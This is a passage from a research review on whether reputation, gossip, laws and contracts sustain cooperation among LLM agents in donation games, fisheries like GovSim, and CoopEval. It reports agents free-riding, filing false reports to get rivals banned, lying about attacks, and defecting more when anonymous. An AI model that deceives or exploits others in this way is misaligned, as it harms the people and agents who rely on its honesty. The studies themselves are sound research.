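The explanation alone raised o4-mini from 20 to 99 percent. Without it, one o4-mini donor reasoned that it could not count on a good signal bringing any benefit, because nobody had agreed on what the signals meant. Its refusal was sensible, since a reputation is useful only if others interpret it the same way and act on it. With ordinary language, models already have such an agreement, because they have all learned from human writing what praise and criticism mean.

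It is less clear whether full messages add anything beyond that. Zhu and colleagues write that digits cannot fully replace messages, because four models gave less with the explained digit than with messages. With five runs per condition, none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error. The other four models did as well with one digit as with messages. In the donation game, a donor either gives or refuses, so a digit can report everything that happened. Words might be more useful for reporting a catch from a lake, because others can judge the catch only if they know how many fish the lake held.

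### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models cooperate only when it benefits them, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it leaves them worse off. o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini show this contrast clearly in the donation game, but the other models fit the pattern less well.

DeepSeek-V3.1 allows the cleanest comparison of chat and reasoning models, because its Chat and Reasoner versions are the same model with extended reasoning off or on. Both versions gave nothing without gossip or when they knew which round was last, and they nearly always gave in the standard game. Reasoning made a clear difference in the donation game only at a discount factor of 0.1, where it lowered giving from 27 percent to 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with gossip, it raised cooperation from 68 to 100 percent. So a chat model can follow incentives too, though somewhat less precisely.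 The classification of models as chat or reasoning is also debatable. The Kimi and Qwen models were classified as reasoning models, but their names include "Instruct", which model makers commonly use for versions that answer without extended reasoning. These two were the least cooperative of the "reasoning" models in the standard game.

The claim responds to an earlier, more pessimistic one by Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), who found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models often free-ride in a public-goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. If all seven agents were in the same group, each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

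In one of the groups, members could also respond to each other's contributions. Each member got 20 extra tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or took away three.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
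| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

All four models without extended reasoning contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. But the table does not show that more reasoning means less cooperation, because o3-mini contributed more at its higher reasoning settings than at its lower ones. The averages for o3-mini at its high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

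The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers in every round and let them exchange no messages, so no agent could earn a reputation. A model that follows incentives would probably free-ride under these conditions, just as most of ALIGN's models did not donate without gossip. The only selfish reason to contribute was the prospect of rewards or penalties in the same round, and o1-mini usually avoided these by joining the group that didn't use them. One of its agents in that group wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

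Zhu and colleagues told their agents to be selfish, but Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal, and o1-mini adopted a selfish one. An owner who forgets to specify an objective may therefore get a free rider. Repeating the public-goods game with identifiers that stay the same from round to round would show whether a record is enough to change that behavior. It would also be a harder test than the donation game, because a group can't withhold the fund from a free rider without withholding it from everyone else. Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may act differently.

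### A stranger's score and one's own

ALIGN's agents could see how gossip might benefit them over many encounters. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to reputation in a single encounter. In each trial, a model played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger, with the same payoffs as in RepuNet. The model saw the stranger's image score, from −5 to 5, and a short history that matched it. The model also read either that its own choice would be recorded for future opponents to see or that its choice was anonymous, with half the trials in each condition.

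The five models were small and free for anyone to download, three with extended reasoning and two without. They cooperated more with strangers who had high scores. Cooperation rates with high-scoring and low-scoring strangers differed by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the others. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the stranger's score, so an agent that only maximized its points would ignore the score. The models seem to habitually treat reputable partners better, much like the German students who refused to help people with bad records, and this habit gives a selfish agent a reason to earn a good reputation.

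Being on record themselves affected the models less, raising cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and by 4 among the others. Gossip had a far greater effect on most of ALIGN's models. However, ALIGN's prompts told agents to be far-sighted and described a continuing game, while these models played one round with a prompt that briefly mentioned future opponents.

Jung and colleagues found elsewhere that an instruction to look ahead can affect cooperation. They had models play 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with the generous ones. Reminding it that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score raised the difference to 80 points. The same reminder did not help a model without extended reasoning. ALIGN's results may therefore depend partly on its instruction to look ahead. That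 instruction was not enough on its own, though, because the reasoning models also had it in the donation game without gossip and never gave.

These figures are averages over two or three models, and individual models can differ widely. In the 30-round games, for instance, the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think hardly distinguished between generous and exploitative opponents. When they saw no score for the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time and the others only 20 percent, so the averages don't support the idea that reasoning models are selfish by default.

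In the anonymous trials, reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the highest score, 5, than against those with a score of 4. A perfect record suggests that the other player will cooperate, which makes cheating that player especially profitable if nobody else will find out.

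## Simulations with a resource that can run out

In the games that RepuNet and ALIGN use, a group that starts badly can recover, but a group that empties a lake of fish cannot. Several simulations have a stock that can run out, and some add something close to a reputation system, such as reports on offenders or opinions that spread from agent to agent. None of them tests self-interested LLM agents on a renewable stock with and without a record of who over-used it. But they show why such stocks collapse, and how the outcome might change when agents can see each other's catches, talk, judge each other or exclude each other.

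### Why the lake collapses in GovSim

GovSim has three versions with the same arithmetic. Besides the lake, there is a pasture, where each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month, and a river, where each pallet of factory goods pollutes 1 percent of the water. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model, which makes 15 runs. Only five models ever kept a resource going for all twelve months:

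| | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Share of the possible catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 55% |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 49% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 52% |
| **Qwen-110B** | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 30% |
| **GPT-4** | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 26% |

Eight other models in the main comparison never kept the resource from running out, and most of them used it up in the first month. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the often-quoted result that no model sustained the resource in more than 54 percent of runs is out of date.

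Poor foresight explains much of the failure. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 percent of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models, although a model that is good at one task is probably good at others. The models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, where they had to relate two quantities, such as sheep and grass. The incentives were identical in all three, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference.

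Adding one sentence to the prompt, a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount as a number, which they often couldn't work out themselves. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared a wider range of prompts in GovSim and found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical appeals, so the number may have helped more than the moral reasoning.

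A sustainable catch posted where everyone can see it would also help agents judge one another's catches.

### What counts as sustainable

Piatti and colleagues define six measures:

- survival time, the number of months before the resource collapses
- survival rate, the share of runs that last all twelve months
- total gain, the amount each agent collects
- efficiency, the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons that a full lake can yield in a year
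- equality, which is 100 percent when every agent collects the same amount
- over-usage, the share of individual catches above the sustainable level

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still uses all of these except efficiency.

Measuring only survival can miss serious damage. Suppose five agents catch 94 tons in the first month. The remaining 6 tons double to 12, and from then on the agents catch 6 tons a month and leave 6. The lake survives the year, so the run counts as a success, but the agents have caught only 160 tons, or 27 percent of what they could have caught.

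*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies LLM agents that share an energy supply, uses a measure that would detect this. Its "reserve gap" records how far, and for how long, a stock stays below the level at which it grows fastest. In the lake example, that level is 50 tons left in the water, which then grow by another 50. The agents leave 44 tons less than that every month. A reputation system could keep the stock just short of collapse and still leave everyone poor, so tests of these systems should report the condition of the stock as well as whether it survives.

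### Visible catches and conversation

Agents in GovSim can see what the others took and then discuss it. To measure how much this discussion matters, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived in more than 10 percent of runs, and over-use rose by 22 percent.

In that comparison, the agents without a discussion may not have seen each other's catches either, because GovSim announces each agent's catch during the discussion period, according to *Theory of Scene* (2026). *Theory of Scene* uses a version of GovSim in which agents can't talk but see every earlier harvest, and are instructed to maximise what they harvest over the long run. Comparing this version with one that showed agents only the size of the stock would reveal the effect of the harvest record without discussion.

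Letting agents see each other's actions could well do harm. Janssen's human participants depleted their resource faster when they knew more about each other's actions and could not yet communicate. An agent that sees others taking more than their share, and can do nothing about it, may do the same.

GovSim's conversations suggest that talk works mainly by helping agents agree on a limit. Piatti and colleagues used a language model to sort the remarks, and it classed 54 percent as negotiation, 45 percent as information, and 1 percent in the category that covers excuses and punishment. The negotiation category includes persuasion and disagreement, so it may contain some criticism, and the model's finer labels matched a human reader's only 72 percent of the time. Still, the agents seem to have spent little time holding each other to account. When an agent took far more than the limit, the others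 expressed concern, and the offender usually avoided the subject.

In GovSim, the experiment with a greedy newcomer comes closest to testing whether scolding restrains a selfish agent. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them, with selfish instructions and no knowledge of the group's history.

| | Standard group | Group with newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs that lasted 12 months** | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
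| **Average months survived** | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| **Average collected per agent** | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| **Equality** | 94% | 72% |

In one run, the newcomer took a lot in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it, so scolding can sometimes work on an agent with selfish instructions. But most groups with a newcomer collapsed, even though all of them had a visible record and the chance to complain. The drop of three surviving runs out of 15 could be due to chance. The fall in equality is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the newcomer often got away with taking more.

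### Newer models and the power to make laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the lake with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The fish grew back as they do in GovSim, but each agent now needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. An agent that caught less had to draw on its savings, and it left the game permanently when its savings ran out.

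In some runs the agents could only talk, while in others they could also propose laws, written as short computer programs. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, move fish between agents or expel a member. The simulation tested each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority applied automatically from then on.

Rehm varied how much the lake could provide. In the easiest setting, it could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35. In the middle setting, the lake's capacity declined until supply averaged exactly what five agents needed. In the hardest, it declined until the lake could no longer feed all five. Each figure is the share of 40 runs in which the group reached the twelfth round and nobody starved:

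| | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| **More than enough fish** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Just enough** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Too few** | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Agents that could only talk sustained the full lake, with at least one agent still alive, in 72.5 percent of runs. That is better than GPT-4o's 8 out of 15, but Rehm's game differs in that agents need to eat, and its runs mix eight models. Stronger models may do better. Over-fishing was still far from solved, since in almost half the runs with plenty of fish the group either collapsed or lost at least one agent to hunger.

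The rise from 52.5 to 75 percent is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211, compared with 0.035 before correction). The benefit appeared in five of the eight models.

Laws in this simulation need no reputation system, because the software tracks every catch and enforces every rule, including catch caps. The result is therefore limited evidence about whether agents would restrain themselves to protect their reputations, but it suggests that a group with enough fish may gain from binding rules as well as talk.

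### Voting to exclude someone

Expelling an over-fisher from the lake is the most direct way for a bad reputation to have consequences. Rehm's agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Of the 2,171 laws they proposed, 17 percent would have expelled a particular agent immediately, and only 1.6 percent of those passed. By comparison, nearly half of the proposals were catch caps, and 35 percent of those passed.

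Most of these agents were not accused of any wrongdoing. Where the lake couldn't feed five, expelling a member was a way to save the rest. But the votes still show what makes agents reluctant to expel a member, and a system that bans over-fishers would have to deal with the same reluctance.

Rehm took an expulsion law that one of the models had written and put edited copies to a vote. When the ballot named an agent who would leave at once, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the ballot gave no name and the expulsion would happen in a later round, 55 percent were. An immediate expulsion that listed only "1 agent" got 15 percent, so delay made more difference than anonymity. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most had not overlooked what the law would do.

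This suggests that a group should set its penalties before anyone breaks the rules. Agents might agree in advance that anyone who exceeds the quota twice loses access to the lake, but balk at voting out a neighbour who has just done so. Rehm didn't test such a law, and voters might be less reluctant to punish a known offender.

There is some evidence that agents would be more willing to expel a proven offender. In another set of ballots, Rehm added a note saying that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions, and support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. A note saying that the expelled agent would die lowered support by only 10 points. A record of catches could supply the missing evidence and warnings, but no ballot tested whether support would then rise, because every ballot concerned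 an agent with no proven offence.

Most groups still starved when expulsion became easier. Rehm let a single agent pass laws without a vote, so every valid expulsion went through, but only 15 percent of these groups avoided starvation. The figure rose to 27.5 percent with extended reasoning, and to the same level with savings that the group could share out. All eleven groups that survived with extended reasoning had lost members, whereas ten of the eleven that survived with savings kept all five.

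### Reports, bans and false accusations

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a fishery in which agents can report each other for breaking the rules, and a banned agent can no longer fish. The lake holds 3,000 fish and regrows more slowly than GovSim's. At most 225 fish regrow each round, so 20 agents could each take about 11 per round indefinitely, but the rules allow each to request 100. All agents can see one another's harvests and post public messages.

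Half the agents in each run were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to fishing. They made others with prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to telling it outright to use reports as a weapon.

In ALIGN's donation game, a selfish recipient has no reason to lie or to tell the truth about a donor. When agents share a lake, however, each benefits if the heaviest over-fishers stop, so it has a selfish reason to report them accurately. The agents with bad training mostly did report accurately there. They filed far more false reports in two other settings, where agents competed for social-media attention or chatbot users.

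A selfish agent on a lake also has a reason to make false reports, since a ban leaves more fish for the others even if the banned agent did nothing wrong. In the fishery, the agents with aggressive prompts filed many false reports. When every report led to an immediate ban, they got most of the population banned within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. In the simplest, a small language model checks each report against the fishing guidelines and the reported agent's recent actions. A harsher version also bans anyone whose report fails the check. The other two remedies use reputation, but they rate agents as reporters rather than as fishers. An agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a score of

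(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, which is high enough for a single report from it to trigger a check. After a rejected report, the score falls to 1/2, and the agent's next accusation needs support from another report to trigger a check. This reduces the number of checks and takes influence away from persistent liars.

An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. The last remedy therefore makes each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the score of an agent with no confirmed reports falls from 0.67 to 0.33, then 0.17, then about 0.10. Under the simpler formula, the score would still be 0.33 after three false reports.

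The results for the fishery show how well each system aimed its bans. A score of 1 is what random bans would achieve, and higher is better:

| Bad agents | No check | Check | Check, false reporters banned | Reporter reputation | Reputation, rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Badly trained** | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| **Told to win at all costs** | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
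| **Given a hint to misuse reports** | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| **Told to misuse reports** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Both reputation systems targeted bans more accurately than the plain check in every row. The version with rising penalties ranked first or second each time. Banning false reporters worked best against agents who lied constantly, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

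These scores measure who gets banned, not whether more fish survived. Another language model judged each agent against guidelines that cover honesty and fish welfare as well as sustainable harvesting, so an agent could count as an offender without over-fishing. The reputation score is based on reporting, so an agent could have an excellent score while emptying the lake. The mechanism would help protect a reputation system for fishers against slander, but it isn't such a system itself.

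Banning an agent can save a shared resource simply by leaving fewer agents to use it. If five agents take 12 units each from GovSim's full lake, they remove 60 and the stock declines. If one is banned, the other four remove 48 and the lake refills. Banning an agent at random would save this lake as well as banning the greediest. To show that agents' records matter, an experiment would have to compare bans based on conduct with the same number of random bans. It should also count what the banned agents lose, since a system that saves the fish by cutting off a few users has not solved the dilemma for everyone.

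### Trained agents that share opinions

In *Harvest*, a simulation researchers have used for years, agents move around a grid and eat apples. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and not at all in areas agents have stripped bare. An agent can fire a beam that temporarily removes another from play. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) gave ten such agents reputations and let them share opinions of one another.

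These agents are neural networks, not language models. Each begins with no knowledge of the game and learns by trial and error which moves bring it the most reward. They can't talk or reason in words, and an "opinion" is a number from −1 to 1.

Wu and Silva set fixed rules for how agents' opinions of each other change. An agent's opinion of another falls when it sees that agent eat one of the last two apples in view, and rises when the other stands next to such an apple and leaves it. When an agent sees no apples, it lowers its opinion of every agent nearby. It also lowers its opinion of any agent that fires at one in good standing, but firing at one with a bad reputation carries no penalty. The rules therefore penalize eating apples only when they are scarce and let agents punish offenders without harming their own reputations, both of which a fishery needs.

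Agents then average their opinions with those of others. Wu and Silva compared four versions of the simulation: one without reputations, one with reputations in which nobody shared opinions, one in which agents shared them within a radius of five, and one in which everybody shared with everybody. They ran each version ten times.

Without reputations, the average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the trees. With reputations, the average harvest passed 110 in all three versions. Wu and Silva judged sustainability by when the agents ate, because early eating is a sign of depletion. Without reputations, the average step at which agents ate fell from about 480 to 260 during training. With reputations, agents ate much later on average, and wider sharing delayed eating further and made the runs more alike.

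Sharing with everyone produced the largest harvests and the best-aimed beams, but also the most unequal harvests. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population and had little chance to recover. Sharing among neighbours kept most of the benefit without that drawback.

This is the clearest evidence that a reputation system can protect a renewable stock. However, Wu and Silva programmed the agents to be rewarded directly for a good reputation. At every step, the software added an agent's reputation to its reward, and a perfect reputation added as much as eating one apple. Since an episode lasted hundreds of steps and an agent ate only about 110 apples, a good reputation could add several times as much reward as all the apples the agent ate.

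For that reason, the experiment can't show whether agents that care only about apples would protect their reputations. Such an agent would do so only if a bad reputation led others to fire beams at it often enough to reduce its harvest. The agents in *Harvest* could see who had a bad reputation and fire at them, so this incentive existed, but the added reward makes it impossible to tell how much it contributed. Running the same simulation with visible reputations and no added reward would separate the effects of the two incentives.

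Even in the version without sharing, the software averaged all the agents' opinions of each agent to calculate the reward. All three versions therefore had a central rating, which may be why sharing changed the size of the harvest so little. No agent lied in these simulations, and Wu and Silva acknowledge that agents that spread false opinions of competitors could weaken the results.

### A record of honesty and a shrinking stock

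One simulation switches a record on and off among LLM agents that share a stock. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5 mini agents built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Polluting industry used up a common "biosphere", as did any soldiers that an agent's clean industry didn't offset. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The agents believed they could restore it, but it could only shrink.

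Each turn, an agent could attack one neighbour, and it could announce its next attack in advance. Some agents could also see a summary of how often each neighbour's announcements had proved true. The table gives the share of the biosphere left at the end:

| | No record of honesty | Record of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents not told they may lie** | 40% | 54% |
| **Agents told they may lie** | 46% | 61% |

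With the record, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out also fell from 13 percent to zero, and somewhat more agents survived.

The reason is unclear. The record covered announcements of war but not consumption, so agents could not use it to identify the heaviest polluters. They lied about as often with the record as without it, and the number of attacks barely changed. The only form of deceit that became rarer was promising peace and then attacking, which made up at most about 2 percent of announcements to begin with. Agents that could tell which neighbours to trust may have kept fewer soldiers and so done less damage. The extra information in the prompt may also have made them generally more cautious.

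Another comparison in the same simulation suggests that a shared resource can last longer for reasons unrelated to restraint. When agents could see how much industry and how many soldiers their neighbours had, the share of the biosphere left rose from 3.5 to 22.6 percent, and attacks almost tripled. Battles destroy soldiers on both sides, and soldiers use up the biosphere, so the extra fighting may have helped preserve it.

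When the stock was large, agents that knew how much of the biosphere remained left 57 percent of it, while agents that didn't know left 73 percent. This is the opposite of the effect the article's abstract claims. When the stock was small, every run ended in collapse, whether or not the agents knew its size. Each condition had only five runs, but the result suggests that showing agents the stock can encourage use while supplies look plentiful. On a lake, it would probably be safer to show the sustainable catch as well.

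### What a direct test would need

Rehm lists reputation among the subjects that follow-ups to GovSim have explored, citing RepuNet, whose games have no stock that can run out. By Rehm's account, the other follow-ups change different parts of the problem. Faulkner and colleagues added elections to the fishery. The winner leads the discussion, but each agent still decides its own catch. Dante compared a commons with and without sanctions. According to Bhandary and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues studied how punishment and learning from others can produce norms in a common-pool game. Reputation probably plays some part whenever agents punish one another, but these comparisons concern leadership, sanctions and norms rather than reputation itself.

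A direct test could start from GovSim with five agents whose only goal is their own long-term catch. The simulation should give them the sustainable amount each month, so that they don't fail because they miscalculate it, and should not reveal which month is the last. After each harvest, the agents would play a donation game in pairs. In one condition, donors would see how much fish each recipient had taken in earlier months. In the other, they would see only the size of the stock. Everything else would be the same. Agents could talk in both conditions, but they couldn't verify any catches mentioned in conversation. If the stock lasted longer in the first condition, the difference would be due to the visible record of catches. Repeating both conditions without the donation game would show whether that record has any effect when agents can't punish one another by refusing to donate.

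Such an experiment would need more runs than most of these studies had. If half the lakes survive without the record and three-quarters survive with it, an experimenter needs about 58 runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. GovSim's original tests had 15 runs per model, and Rehm had 40 per condition spread over eight models. Cost is one obstacle because each simulated month requires many model calls for decisions and conversation, so Rehm recommends that future researchers use a cheaper simulation.

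## Reputation compared with repetition, mediators and contracts

Reputation is one way to stop selfish agents from defecting. A platform designer could instead have the same agents interact repeatedly, offer them a third party that acts on their behalf, or let them sign enforceable agreements. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, compared these options using the same models and games, and reputation came last. This result seems at odds with the success of RepuNet and ALIGN. One of CoopEval's games is a public-goods game, but none has a stock that can run out.

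### Four ways to change a Prisoner's Dilemma

In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0.

With repetition, the same two agents keep playing, and after each round there is an 80 percent chance of another. If both play grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10 points. Defecting in the first round earns 3 points in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 7.

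With reputation, agents are paired at random each round and see a record of their partner's last three rounds. One version of the record shows only the rounds the partner played. The other adds higher-order history, which covers the earlier rounds of the partner's opponents, their opponents, and so on. If new partners punish a defection as the old partner would have, the incentive to cooperate is similar to that in a repeated game.

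A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates its move, following a plan that everyone knows. A good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2 points and acting alone earns at most 1. If the other agent acts alone, the mediator defects, as a selfish agent would. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, even in a single round.

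A contract attaches payments to moves. Suppose a defector must pay the other agent 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating also earns 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the other agent does, which removes the dilemma.

CoopEval's agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The software picks the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. A contract takes effect only if every agent then signs it.

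### The theorem

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish agents. If a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism can sustain the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough probability of another round, whereas mediators and contracts work without any future rounds.

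In all the proofs, agents follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, under the threat that everyone returns to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. For mediators and contracts, the plan also covers proposals and votes. Agents propose and approve only the design that makes cooperation worthwhile, and they defect if another design wins.

The proof for reputation has agents follow a strict version of the standing rule. Every agent starts good and becomes permanently bad if it fails to cooperate when the others in its match are good. To apply this rule, an agent must know whether a past defection was against a good agent, which depends on how that agent had treated its own partners, and so on back to the first round. The proof therefore requires agents to have the complete higher-order history.

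The agents in the experiments saw only three rounds. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues proved a weaker result, a Nash equilibrium in which agents might not want to carry out the punishment when it is called for. The strategy in this proof is also crude, because it defects whenever the visible histories contain anything except full cooperation and so punishes the victim of a defection as well as the culprit. One erratic agent could set off the kind of contagion that Kandori described.

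As with gossip in the donation game, universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

### Six models and four dilemmas

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own total points. The prompts left out the names of the games and labelled the moves "A0", "A1" and so on, so that the models could not simply recall a textbook answer.

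Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played the three-player public-goods game described at the start and a trust game, a version of the investment game in which both sides decide at the same time. The fourth game was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus 2 points for the player who chose it and minus 2 for the other. Each player gains by choosing a number just below the other's, until both choose 2.

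The table rescales the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
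| **Reputation, higher-order history** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not tested |
| **Reputation, partner's rounds only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, where each agent faces one partner. In the public-goods game, the closest of the four to a shared resource, it raised contributions from 3 percent to only 10 or 17 percent. Much of the loss of cooperation occurred before any agent had a record. In the first round of the public-goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut at least half the time.

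The record also did not protect agents that contributed. The two Gemini versions earned the least of the six models in the public-goods game with reputation. With higher-order history, both earned less than the 1 point they would have had if nobody had contributed. When the same agents stayed together, Gemini without extended reasoning earned the most.

A fifth game, the stag hunt, suggests that the models could use the reputation setting when cheating brought no advantage. Two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other should settle for a hare. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so agents need only trust each other to do it. With reputation, the average payoff was 4.96 or 4.89 out of 5, depending on the version, higher than with any other mechanism.

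### Why reputation has no evolutionary result

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to the models that earn more. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the higher-earning models grow over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, disappeared from the population. Cooperation became nearly full when the simulation included repetition, mediators or contracts.

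The simulation needs a fixed table of what each model earns against the others. No such table exists under reputation, because an agent's earnings in a match depend on how both partners behaved in earlier matches, and therefore on the whole population. The researchers would have had to replay the game with a new mix of models at each step, which would have taken far more model calls.

Reputation's last-place ranking therefore describes an even mix of six models. Selection might have raised reputation's score, as it did for repetition, but in the public-goods game it could also have lowered the score, since the models most willing to contribute at the start earned the least.

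### Three puzzling results

Agents with more history cooperated less, although the theorem needs the longer history. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra information, or the way the prompt laid it out, confused the models. Three rounds are also too few to apply the standing rule fully, so the agents had more to read without getting the full benefit. The difference was largest in the trust game. There may be no real difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the longer history did slightly better in two of five combinations of history length and continuation probability and worse in the other three.

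Cooperation seemed to increase when future rounds were less likely, although this weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where agents saw only their partner's rounds, the score was 0.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7, 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9.

The scoring alone could produce this pattern. The experimenters ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, in line with the continuation probability. The first three rounds make up about two-thirds of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7, but no more than about a third at 0.9. If cooperation starts fairly high and then declines, the score is higher at 0.7 even if the agents behave identically at both probabilities. Cooperation under repetition, which probably declined less, hardly varied with the continuation probability. Publishing the cooperation rate for each round would show whether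 the scoring explains the pattern.

The result also conflicts less than it seems to with ALIGN, which found that patience increased giving. Zhu and colleagues counted all encounters equally and included a discount factor too low for giving to be worthwhile. All three discount factors in CoopEval are above 0.5, the threshold for its Prisoner's Dilemma, so theory allows cooperation at each of them.

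Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This may reflect timing rather than a failure to reward good conduct. Agents had no record only in the first round, and by the time an agent met a partner with a good record, others had probably already cheated that agent. A selfish agent should care more about how partners treat cooperators compared with defectors. Agents defected against recent defectors 80 to 100 percent of the time, so having a good record may still have helped.

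### Why RepuNet and ALIGN did better

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public-goods game, CoopEval's rescaled score is also the share of cooperative moves, with early rounds counting more. Its better reputation system thus reached 41 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against 93 percent for RepuNet in its own version. ALIGN's donors gave in 86 percent of encounters, averaged over its eight models. The three systems differ in all five parts of a reputation system, and in who took part:

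| | RepuNet | ALIGN | CoopEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who observes** | the partner | the recipient | the software |
| **Who judges** | each agent, using listed traits | the recipient | each reader, with no common rule |
| **Form of the record** | a sentence and a score | a message in one of five tones | moves and points |
| **How it spreads** | gossip to chosen listeners | a public log | the software shows it to the next partner |
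| **Consequences** | defection and lost ties | refusal to donate | defection |
| **Choice of partner** | partly free | none | none |
| **Instructions** | half altruistic, half selfish | all selfish | all selfish |
| **Models in a group** | one | one | six |

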